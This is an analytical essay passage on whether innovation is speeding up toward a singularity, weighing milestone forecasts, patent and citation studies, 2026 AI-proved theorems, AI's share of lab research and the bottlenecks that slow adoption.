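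The joke works because the razor data look like the milestone data. Gillette's safety razor appeared in 1903, and razors with two, three, four and five blades followed in 1971, 1998, 2003 and 2006, after gaps of 68, 27, 5 and 3 years. If the gaps had kept shrinking at the same average rate, the number of blades would have become infinite before the end of 2007. Twenty years later, Gillette's main razors still have five. Blades are much easier to count than milestones, so better data would not have made the forecast correct.

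Modis made the clearest serious forecast of this kind, although he didn't believe it. In 2012 he fitted two curves to his 28 milestones. One was exponential in the number of milestones, so each gap between milestones was a constant fraction of the one before. The other was bell-shaped, and its gaps would soon begin to lengthen.

| Curve | Forecast dates of the next milestones |
|---|---|
| Exponential | 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020, 2021 |
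| Bell-shaped | 2033, 2078, 2146, 2270, 2515 |

By 2022, the exponential curve gave a new milestone every six days, with infinite change less than a year later. This is the tempo definition in the form of a dated prediction, and it failed. In an update some twenty years after his first forecast, Modis, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, pointed out that none of the milestones due in 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared. (The first date is a year earlier than in his 2012 table.)

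He later decided that AI, which he dated to 2023, was as important as the internet. Neither curve had predicted this well. The bell-shaped curve had put the milestone ten years later, but the exponential curve had predicted at least five milestones by 2023.

Korotayev's hyperbola gives a slower schedule. If we start from the internet in 1995 and apply the formula repeatedly, the next milestones fall in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Each would have to matter as much as the Industrial Revolution, which is on the same list. A defender of the formula could propose deep learning, mRNA vaccines and two generations of AI models, but would have to show that each meets that standard. By December 2026, the formula gives about one such event a year.

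Modis now expects the rate of milestones to fall. With AI added, his curve puts the next milestone at 2050–2052 and the one after it at 2085–2092. Even at the peak of the curve, which he places at about the present, milestones are 27 or 28 years apart. He adds that the gaps have recently been shrinking more slowly.

But his evidence for a decline is thin. He fitted the curve to 13 milestones, all of them before its peak, and he can't calculate a value for AI until the next milestone arrives. He chose a symmetrical bell-shaped curve because he thinks natural growth always slows eventually. That may well be true, but a curve of that shape would show a coming decline even if the data contained no sign of one. The curve's poor forecast for AI is another reason for caution.

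### The grandmother argument

Some people doubt the acceleration because of what they have seen in their own families. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, born in 1956, compares his lifetime with that of his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008) lists what reached people during her lifetime: electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, plastics, nuclear power, the computer, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Child mortality in industrialised countries also fell by 80 percent. In his own lifetime, he had mainly seen information technology grow and the birth-control pill arrive, and people had walked on the moon "with little to come of it".

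The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson made a similar case in an editorial for the magazine Postscripts, arguing that the Singularity had already happened. His mother grew up in a small town in Kentucky, where a trip to a city thirty miles away meant a night on a steamboat. Later the same trip took an hour by car, and she flew to New York for his wedding. Two weeks before she died, her daughter phoned from Thailand. Bisson thought innovation had since slowed, and that newer inventions merely refined older ones. He saw the iPod as a development of the Victrola record player and the internet as a development of the telephone and television.

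These accounts have an advantage over the milestone charts because they cover innovations in use, as the tempo definition requires, and describe how much people's lives changed. They also run against memory's usual bias toward recent events, since both men considered the distant changes larger than the ones they had lived through.

Nordmann's comparison is not quite fair, though, because he set about 80 years of his grandmother's life against 52 of his own. Also, after child mortality has fallen by 80 percent a few times, few deaths are left to prevent, so a smaller drop later would not show that medicine had slowed down. Bisson makes the opposite of the usual mistake by dividing recent history too coarsely. He counts the iPod as only a better Victrola, but by that standard a car was only a better carriage. He also insisted that computers would never tell us anything we hadn't told them to,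 which now looks wrong.

Several commenters on Nordmann's article thought he had overlooked recent changes. The reader who listed the Walkman began by agreeing with him but changed his mind as the list grew. Another pointed out that the article's illustration showed a very large light bulb and a very small personal computer.

Modis's list of milestones allows a rough comparison of the two lifetimes. Nordmann's grandmother lived through two milestones, dated 1903 and 1949, in about 80 years. Someone born in 1956 has also lived through two, the internet and AI, in about 70 years. Under Korotayev's formula, the grandmother should have seen one or two milestones and the person born in 1956 about seven. The list fits a roughly steady rate much better than the hyperbola, at least for the past century and a half.

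### Larger samples of smaller innovations

Statistical studies don't rely on a couple of dozen hand-picked events, but nearly everything they count is a much smaller innovation than the personal computer.

In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner took about 7,200 events from a reference book on the history of science and technology and divided the number in each decade by the world's population at the time. Innovations per head peaked in 1873. By 2005 the rate had fallen to about seven a year for every billion people, the same as in 1600. He also found that American patents per head had peaked in 1915.

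The tempo definition concerns the gap between innovations, which depends on their total number, not the number per person. The world had roughly 550 million people in 1600 and 6.5 billion in 2005. At seven innovations per billion people a year, there were about four innovations in 1600 and 45 in 2005, so the average gap shrank from three months to about eight days. Huebner's data show fewer innovations per person in 2005 than in 1873, but they are consistent with a large rise in the total since 1600.

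The number of events also depends on which ones the editors of one book chose to include. If they gave each recent decade about the same number of pages, innovations per head would fall simply because the population grew. But editors usually favour recent events, which would hide a decline.

Smart, who had predicted that technological change would become effectively instantaneous, replied in the same journal. He argued that more and more innovation happens inside machines and technical systems, where people don't notice it as a series of separate events. This is plausible for, say, the thousands of small improvements inside a chip. But it is an odd defence of the idea that innovation will seem instantaneous, because innovations that nobody notices can't seem instantaneous. The argument would also be hard to disprove, since a lack of visible innovations would count in its favour.

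The economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it takes to keep technology improving. They defined research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate of the technology ÷ number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimated the number of researchers from research spending, adjusted for the wages of skilled workers. The number of transistors on a computer chip had grown by about 35 percent a year since the early 1970s. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as at the start, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level. The paper found similar declines in farming and medicine.

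For the American economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. These figures imply that the rate at which better technology raised output had fallen by a little under half. If a large innovation is one that raises output by 1 percent, large innovations were arriving less often than in the 1930s.

This is probably the strongest evidence against a general speed-up, but it combines improvements of every size and can't show how many were large. It also measures progress in percentages, so the same percentage represents a larger absolute gain as the total grows. Doubling the transistor count of Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 meant adding 2,300 transistors, while a doubling in 2014 meant adding more than a billion. Each researcher was adding far more transistors than before but contributing a much smaller percentage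 increase. The data end before AI could have had much effect on research productivity.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) looked at how new work affects what people cite. In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, they studied 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. A disruptive work makes later authors stop citing the work it built on. In its simplest form, the index they used is

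*CD* = (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b* + *c*)

where *a* is the number of later works that cite only the new work, *b* is the number that cite both it and its predecessors, and *c* is the number that cite only the predecessors. If these numbers are 60, 20 and 20, the index is 0.4. It ranges from −1 for work that purely consolidates existing knowledge to 1 for work that entirely replaces it.

Five years after publication, the average index for physical science papers was 0.36 for those published in 1945 and about zero for those published in 2010. Averages for patents fell by roughly 79 to 92 percent between 1980 and 2010, depending on the field. Averages are weak evidence about large innovations, because thousands of minor papers can lower them without reducing the number of major ones. Park and colleagues also reported that the number of highly disruptive works had stayed almost constant. That result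 is more relevant to the tempo definition and implies that the gaps between such works were neither shrinking nor growing.

*Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba, Tori and colleagues, 2024) disputes the decline. If a database has no references for a paper, the index can't count any citations to the paper's predecessors. Both *b* and *c* are then zero, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Such papers are more common in the older data, often because the database is incomplete. Holst and colleagues found that the decline largely disappeared when they excluded these papers.

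Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that a substantial decline remains after they exclude papers with missing references, even with the data and version of the index that their critics prefer. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the remaining decline is large enough to matter. The criticism also affects the finding that the number of highly disruptive works has stayed constant, because papers with missing references would be counted among them.

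Citations are a poor guide to old patents because American patents did not list them systematically until 1947. In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, the economists Kelly, Papanikolaou, Seru and colleagues (2021) instead compared the words in patents going back to the mid-nineteenth century. They divided each patent's similarity to patents of the following ten years by its similarity to those of the previous five, so a patent scores highly if it differs from earlier ones but resembles later ones. A patent on the telephone, for example, would use words that were rare before it and common afterwards.

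They counted the top tenth of patents as breakthroughs, after adjusting for year-to-year differences in the average score. This comes closer to counting large innovations than Park's average does, but a tenth of several million patents is still hundreds of thousands, and most of those were much smaller innovations than the telephone. The adjustment also removes some of any long-term rise or fall, so the method detects waves better than steady trends.

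Breakthroughs per head of the American population came in three waves, one in the second half of the nineteenth century, one in the 1920s and 1930s, and one that began around 1980 with computers, telecommunications and genetics. The total number of breakthroughs would show more growth, because the population was about five times as large in 1990 as in 1880. Because of the waves, the trend depends on which decades are compared. Innovation appears to speed up between the 1960s and the 1990s but to slow down between the 1930s and the 1960s.

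## Whether faster invention brings faster innovation

Even if the past shows no clear speed-up, a burst could still come, because AI may change who does the inventing. The case for such a burst needs three premises:

1. Superhuman intelligence will produce inventions much faster than people do.
2. A shortage of inventions is what limits the rate of innovation.
3. People and firms will put inventions to use as fast as they appear.

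Suppose inventors produce *i* = 10 large inventions a year, firms can build and test *b* = 12, and users can take up *u* = 15. The rate of innovation is the smallest of the three numbers, min(*i*, *b*, *u*), or 10 a year. If AI raises *i* to 100, the rate of innovation rises only to 12, and the other 88 inventions each year join a growing backlog, which is Vinge's glut of technical riches. Innovations still come about once a month, even though inventions arrive less than four days apart.

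### The mathematics of autumn 2026

The best evidence that AI speeds up invention comes from mathematics. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a language model had for the first time settled a fairly well-known open problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Exactly six months later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The table lists five of the largest results from October and November.

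| Result | What it settles | Date announced | Days since the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture | For many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as the hardest puzzles whose answers are easy to check | 6 October | – |
| Existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory | The theory behind the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined | 26 October | 20 |
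| Riemann hypothesis | How regularly the prime numbers are spread | 20 November | 25 |
| VP ≠ VNP | A certain formula has no short recipe made only of additions and multiplications | 23 November | 3 |
| Strongly polynomial linear programming | An efficient method exists whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how long the numbers are | 24 November | 1 |

Announcement dates are a poor guide to when the proofs were found, so the gaps may not have collapsed at the end as they seem to. *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a sceptical blog post, quotes OpenAI's statement that its models had a Yang–Mills proof on 9 September. The company waited to announce the proof until it had translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It finished the translation on 16 October. OpenAI's manuscript on the Unique Games Conjecture is dated 23 September, so the two proofs probably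 came in the opposite order from their announcements. Rivalry may also bring announcements closer together. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day.

The size of the October release is more informative than any gap. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson counted 372 major results in the release. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, they included solutions to 90 of the 500 problems on one list of the most important in mathematics. A single model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with one standard prompt, and used an average of three hours of computing per solution. The manuscripts that Aaronson links to are dated between 23 September and 5 October. If the rest date from the same 13 days, the model produced about 29 results a day.

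That rate depends on how many computers OpenAI used, because copies of the model can work on different problems at the same time. Such a burst could happen even if each round of work never got shorter. For comparison, Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls that mathematicians ran 16 "polymath" projects, large open collaborations on the internet, between 2009 and 2021.

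Experts had not expected this. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) admits thinking in January that the Unique Games Conjecture would take another 10 to 20 years to resolve. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. A panel of skilled forecasters put the chance of anyone solving another of the seven Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2026 at only 10 percent.

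The Riemann hypothesis is much weaker evidence that AI is outpacing people than the release of hundreds of results at once. One person working alone may have come close to the same result at about the same time. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement, though the draft still has gaps, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*

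This pace may not last. Defector points out that good conjectures are limited in number, and that mathematicians have come up with new ones slowly, while struggling with the old ones. Much of the autumn's burst may therefore have come from clearly stated problems that people had accumulated over a century and a half. A model that can solve a fifth of the leading problems in one go can do so only a few times before the list runs out. The burst would continue if AI also learned to pose good new problems, but proving conjectures is little evidence that it can.

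To a few people, the pace already felt like a singularity as defined by tempo. In a blog post of 25 November, Aaronson described a dinner where he and his colleagues were still trying to take in VP ≠ VNP. Before dessert, they learned that OpenAI had found the exact limit on how fast a computer can multiply large matrices. During dessert, they learned of another paper, on the Fourier transform, a basic tool for processing signals. He wrote that the week was much like how he had always imagined the start of an AI singularity, and hoped that it would be a singularity only for "our little corner of the world that involves hard math problems".

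### Whether a proof is an innovation

A proof usually isn't an innovation in the sense used here, because an innovation has to change what people or firms do. Many proofs aren't inventions either. The Riemann hypothesis, if true, is true whether or not anyone proves it, and most mathematicians already believe it.

Testing for prime numbers shows how little a great theorem can change in practice. Banks and websites use encryption that needs large primes. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller devised a test that always gives the right answer if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis is true, and Alpöge's proof covers that form. For a number with 2,048 binary digits, the best-known version takes up to 2(ln *n*)² rounds, or about 4 million. Software instead runs a few dozen rounds with randomly chosen values. Each round misses a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so the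 chance that 40 rounds all miss it is at most 4⁻⁴⁰, or about one in 10²⁴. Miller's test would take about 100,000 times as long to remove that small risk, so nobody will switch to it.

New algorithms come closer to being inventions, since someone could run them. OpenAI's method multiplies two *n* × *n* matrices in about *Cn*^2.25 steps, where *C* is a constant, while the schoolbook method takes about *n*³, so the new method is faster only when *n*^0.75 is greater than *C*. If *C* were a million, *n* would have to exceed 100 million, and each matrix would have 10¹⁶ entries. According to Mowshowitz's survey, nobody had yet found a case in which the method was faster in practice. The later result on the exact limit won't make chatbots or computers any faster either, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years*.

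The linear programming result is similar. Linear programming finds the cheapest or most profitable plan that satisfies a list of constraints, and airlines and refineries use it every day. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, describes it as one of the two big open problems in optimisation, both of which OpenAI solved in the same week. But firms already have programs that solve nearly all their real problems quickly, so a guarantee about the worst case may save them very little. The simplex method, a standard way to do linear programming, moves from corner to corner of a many-sided shape. The other result, a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, shows that some of these shapes have corners so far apart that no route between them is short.

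Several of the other proofs are also negative. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that certain better approximations aren't worth looking for. In November an AI system proved a conjecture by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis, ruling out a class of possible speed-ups for quantum computers. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the proof did not change how anyone would build a quantum computer. Results like these can save researchers years of effort, but they affect other people only through the work researchers do instead.

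Understanding a proof also helps people build on it. According to Aaronson, hardly anyone had understood any of OpenAI's results as of 7 October. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Even Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts of the Riemann proof that Claude had worked out. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that people used to check a proof by following its reasoning, which also taught them why the result was true, but a computer can now certify a result long before anyone can explain it.

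This lag might be short. Alpöge posted 17 million lines of Lean code on a Friday, and by Saturday independent mathematicians had run it through several checking programs. Others soon cut it to 300,000 lines. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained OpenAI's matrix method within three weeks of its release. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a more readable version of the Unique Games proof and got one. Aaronson still thought that understanding all of the solutions might take years. Even then, the delay would hold up further innovation only where people, rather than machines, have to build on them.

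Cryptography may be the exception, since an attacker could use a serious new weakness the day they learned of it. But replacing the world's encryption is slow. For example, a 2022 US government plan to move to codes that quantum computers can't break aimed to finish by 2035. Aaronson wrote in November that he was virtually certain the AI laboratories had major unpublished results in cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that they were restricting access to the weaknesses they had found, which they believe pose no immediate threat to the public. A near-instantaneous innovation is therefore possible in this field, but it would break existing encryption, and the laboratories are deliberately delaying it.

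### How much research AI does

Proving theorems is unusual work because a computer can check the answer. AI companies' own research is a better test of whether AI speeds up invention in general, since it combines ideas, code, experiments and judgment. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks staff assigned them that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 percent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

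Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic would like investors to believe that the share is high, so the estimate is best taken as rough.

Brooks's formula for software tools, 1/(1 − *a*), gives a rough idea of how much these shares could speed up the work if *a* is redefined as the share that AI does instantly.

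| Share of work that AI takes over | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26 percent | 1.35 times |
| 50 percent | 2 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times |
| 99 percent | 100 times |

On this reckoning, Claude's share in August could have sped up Anthropic's research by at most about a third. That is a long way from a burst, but the formula also shows why a modest effect today is weak evidence against a large one soon. Most of the gain comes at the end, when people have only a small part of the work left. (OpenAI's 46 percent doesn't belong in the table, because it is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and they probably keep back the ones they expect an agent to fail.)

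The formula treats the amount of work as fixed, which may be too pessimistic because agents can also run thousands of checks and experiments that nobody would have paid a person to do. But research also needs computers, and a two-month training run still takes two months, however quickly someone thinks of it. This is the same minimum generation time that keeps Ord's rounds of improvement from shrinking to nothing.

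It is also unclear how far skill at mathematics carries over to other kinds of invention. Understanding AI raises the possibility that whatever solved the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. Results in physics have been mixed. According to Defector, an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) trying to develop a realistic quantum theory of gravity, without success. Matt Pines, the head of a start-up that uses AI for physics, says in UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* that people in physics still have to confirm a computer's results by experiment.

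So the claim that AI speeds up invention is true of mathematics, partly true of AI research and largely untested elsewhere.

### More code than software

Software is the best place to see what happens after invention speeds up, because AI has made it much cheaper to write and researchers can measure output at several stages. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but the number of software releases by only 30 percent (described in MIT Sloan, 2026, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). Downloads did not rise to match.

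At the top of that range, programmers did 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, so each release took more than twice as much coding as before. Some of the extra code may have made the releases better, which a count of releases doesn't measure. But most of it probably met a bottleneck, because somebody still had to decide what to build, check that it worked and fit it together with everything else, and AI had sped up these jobs less than it had sped up writing code.

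The download figures are the more serious problem for anyone who expects a burst of innovation. A release that nobody installs is at most an invention, not an innovation. People have limited time and a limited number of problems that a new program could solve. If they already had more programs than they could try, a third more would hardly change what they use. The figures fit Hanson's remark that there had always been more ideas than people could implement.

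*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) is more encouraging about the earlier stages. It followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the firm's code) per developer did double, and the share that the firm later undid did not rise. If AI had produced a lot of bad code, that share would probably have risen.

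Still, the firm had told its developers to produce more, which they could do by cutting the same work into smaller pieces. And if the number of changes doubles while the share that must be undone stays constant, someone has to undo twice as many. But the study does show that a determined organisation can push through far more changes without an obvious collapse in quality, which is decent evidence that the bottleneck after coding isn't fixed. If human reviewers are the slowest step, a firm can let AI do more of the reviewing. The limit would then move to the next step, which for software seems to be the users.

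### What the productivity figures can show

If large innovations were coming into use much faster, output per hour should eventually rise much faster too. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. That is at the low end of the range for the past two years and below the average for the quarter-century after the Second World War.

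If a large innovation is one that raises output by 1 percent, American growth of about 2 percent a year amounts to about two large innovations a year, even if technology caused all of it. One a week would have raised output by 68 percent in a year. Errors in the statistics are too small to hide such a difference, so no general burst of innovation in use had reached the American economy by September 2026.

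A burst may still be coming. The quarter ended before the proofs of October and November, and the Solow paradox shows that such effects can take decades to appear. Spending on data centres also makes the figures harder to interpret, because it raises output during construction whether or not anyone later uses the computers well. Productivity figures are useful for ruling out a burst in the recent past but nearly useless for detecting one at its start.

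### A field where new ideas spread in minutes

Innovation doesn't always have to wait for users. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) argues that in one part of science, results already spread almost without delay. He attributes this to three practices that came together over the previous decade: researchers put their data online, share code that anyone can rerun exactly, and compete on public challenges with a common dataset, an agreed score and a leaderboard. He calls the combination "frictionless reproducibility".

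With all three practices in place, a researcher who hears about an experiment at another institution can start running it, or a modified version, within minutes or even seconds. A script can sometimes do the whole job. He writes that progress seems notably slower in fields that have only one or two of the practices. Machine learning had gone furthest in adopting them, and he thinks this explains its rapid progress better than any special power in its methods. He believes other techniques would have improved in much the same way if deep learning had never taken off.

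Donoho rejected "AI Singularity" as a description of what was happening. In his view, outsiders saw a steady flow of innovations and wrongly concluded that a mysterious superpower had emerged. He still used the word "singularity" for the change he described, which is very close to instantaneous innovation in the sense of a vanishing lag. Ordinary researchers bring this change about, without any superhuman mind, by removing the friction between one person's result and the next person's work.

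His counterfactual about deep learning is hard to test, and a field can share everything and still run out of good ideas. But the mathematics of 2026 fits his account surprisingly well. Lean gives mathematicians a shared library, code that anyone can rerun, and a program that accepts or rejects proofs. Lists of open problems supply the challenges. Referees would have needed many months to check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on paper, but checking it in Lean took a day.

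Donoho's argument, however, applies only to researchers who share the same tools and can adopt a new method by downloading a file. A hospital can download the code for a new method of reading X-rays just as quickly, but it then has to test the method on its own patients, train its staff and find out who is liable for mistakes.

### A century in a decade, or decades of diffusion

The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) make perhaps the best case for a great speed-up in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The human part of the thinking that goes into research grows by less than 5 percent a year. They estimate that the AI part is growing more than 500 times as fast, because companies keep adding computers, using them better and training more capable models. Once AI can do most of what researchers do, total research effort would jump. Even if ideas keep getting harder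 to find, as the falling research productivity before AI suggests, they think the extra effort could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less.

This argument doesn't depend on a single genius machine. It also partly addresses the objection about experiments. Machines that think using few resources could design each experiment more carefully, replace some experiments with simulations and direct many more at once. Robots might later build laboratories and factories, which would ease the physical limits too.

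A century of progress in a decade is only a tenfold speed-up. If technology normally raises output by 2 percent a year, a century of progress multiplies output by about 7.2. Fitting that into ten years means growth of about 22 percent a year, or one innovation worth 1 percent of output every 18 days. The three years from the start of the Manhattan Project to Hiroshima would shrink to less than four months. Life at that speed would be frightening, but people would see each innovation coming and have at least some time to argue about it.

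MacAskill and Moorhouse worry mainly that society wouldn't keep up, and that governments would face one hard and irreversible decision after another. They support the claim that invention will speed up, but give reasons to doubt that the use of inventions will keep pace.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish four steps: AI methods are invented, firms build products with them, individuals decide to adopt those products, and the products spread through the economy. They argue that faster invention speeds up only the first step, because each later step depends on how quickly people, organisations and laws can change.

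Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity as an example. Factories that replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread more slowly in fields where mistakes can kill people, such as medicine and driving, because firms and regulators need evidence that they can get only through careful use. They also warn against measuring adoption by the number of users. In a 2024 survey, about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

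That survey is now old, and AI has improved enormously since. The argument about organisations has held up better, and the gap between coding and downloads is what we would expect from it. Its weak point is the assumption that people do the adopting. When a company replaces the model behind a service that millions already use, every user has the new one by the next morning and nobody has to learn much. Firms that let agents write code can change tools without retraining programmers. Electricity could not spread this way, because factories had to be physically rearranged to make good use of it.

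Much of the disagreement comes from confusing delays with limits on capacity. Suppose testing a new drug takes eight years. If any number of trials can run at once, the delay only postpones a burst of approvals, and ten times as many promising drugs still lead to ten times as many approvals. But if there are enough patients and doctors for only 100 trials at a time, 100/8 = 12.5 trials can finish each year, no matter how many drugs are waiting.

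Better invention can help even then. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval, so those 12.5 trials yield about one new drug a year. If AI could identify the successful drugs in advance, the same number of trials would yield more than twelve. That tenfold speed-up would require no extra patients, and it is a better reply to Narayanan and Kapoor than an appeal to the machines' intelligence. But once every trial succeeds, the only ways to go faster are to run more trials or shorter ones.

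### Vinge's scenarios without a Singularity

Vinge took seriously the possibility that the Singularity might not happen, and usually saw software as the likely cause. In 1993 he sketched a future without a Singularity, in which hardware stalls because nobody can automate the increasingly complicated work of designing it. Vinge (2005) called a later version of this scenario "Legacy Software Forever" in a talk at a conference of the computing association USENIX. He offered a mock law for it, in which the most software can achieve grows only with the logarithm of hardware power.

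Under that law, each doubling of hardware power adds the same fixed amount to what software can do. Suppose today's computers are 1,000 times as powerful as some early machine, which is about ten doublings. Another thousandfold improvement would add ten more, making computers only twice as useful as they are today. Even if hardware power kept growing exponentially, innovation would advance only linearly.

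Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, imagined how progress might stall. Ever larger software projects fail, some so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers stop paying for faster chips that they can't exploit, so manufacturers slow down, even though they haven't reached a physical limit. Research into new materials then stalls because it needed the faster computers. He called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured old nerds in 2040 asking where the Singularity was. He still considered the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

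By late 2026 this scenario looks much less likely than it did in 2007. One of its symptoms was that writing software would remain a job for human engineers, but AI now writes a great deal of it. However, his 2005 list of symptoms also included increasingly bloated software "with less and less payoff", and the finding that 180 percent more coding led to 30 percent more releases looks uncomfortably similar.

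Both talks mention "Edelson's Law", named after Steve Edelson. In the 2005 version, the number of inventions that could be made but aren't grows exponentially. Vinge blamed the speed of progress and the failure of merely human minds to keep up with it. This problem is nearly the reverse of his glut, which more inventors would make worse. Under Edelson's Law, the knowledge needed for the inventions already exists, but there are too few inventors to make them.

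Both conditions seem to hold today, in different fields. Mathematics was under Edelson's Law, with thousands of problems that someone with enough time and breadth could have solved, and AI solved hundreds of them in weeks. Consumer software is closer to a glut. A shortage of inventions therefore limits innovation in some activities but not others, and the claim that it limits "technology" in general is probably missing a step in its argument.

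### Where innovation could come to seem instantaneous

Innovation is most likely to seem instantaneous where a machine can invent something, check it and put it to use without waiting for physical processes or anyone's consent. Few activities meet all these conditions today, but some come close.

| Activity | What sets the pace once ideas are cheap | Prospect |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Computer checks, then human understanding | Already close for the proofs, slower for their meaning |
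| Improving a program that people already use | Testing and review, which AI can increasingly do | Could become very fast |
| Attacking software or encryption | Almost nothing for the attacker | Could be instantaneous, with a repair that takes years |
| Launching new programs | The time and attention of users | Many inventions, few innovations |
| Medicines and materials | Experiments | Faster, but in steps of months or years |
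| Chips, power and transport | Construction | Years, unless robots do the building |
| Driving, banking and medical care | Law, liability and trust | As fast as regulators and the public allow |

Legal obstacles differ from the others because people can remove them in a day. In an emergency, an approval that normally takes years can take weeks, as happened with vaccines in 2020. Changing the law can't shorten the time that concrete needs to set or that a disease needs to develop. A government could therefore speed up innovation suddenly, but only in fields where getting permission is the slowest step.

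AI would speed up the tempo definition's two examples by very different amounts. A new machine as important as the personal computer would still need factories, shops and buyers with money to spend, and AI might cut its 25 years to ten or five but hardly to a week. Object-oriented programming spread slowly mostly because programmers needed time to learn it. Agents that write most of a firm's code could adopt a method like that and rewrite the old programs in it over a weekend, though the people who use those programs might not notice any difference.
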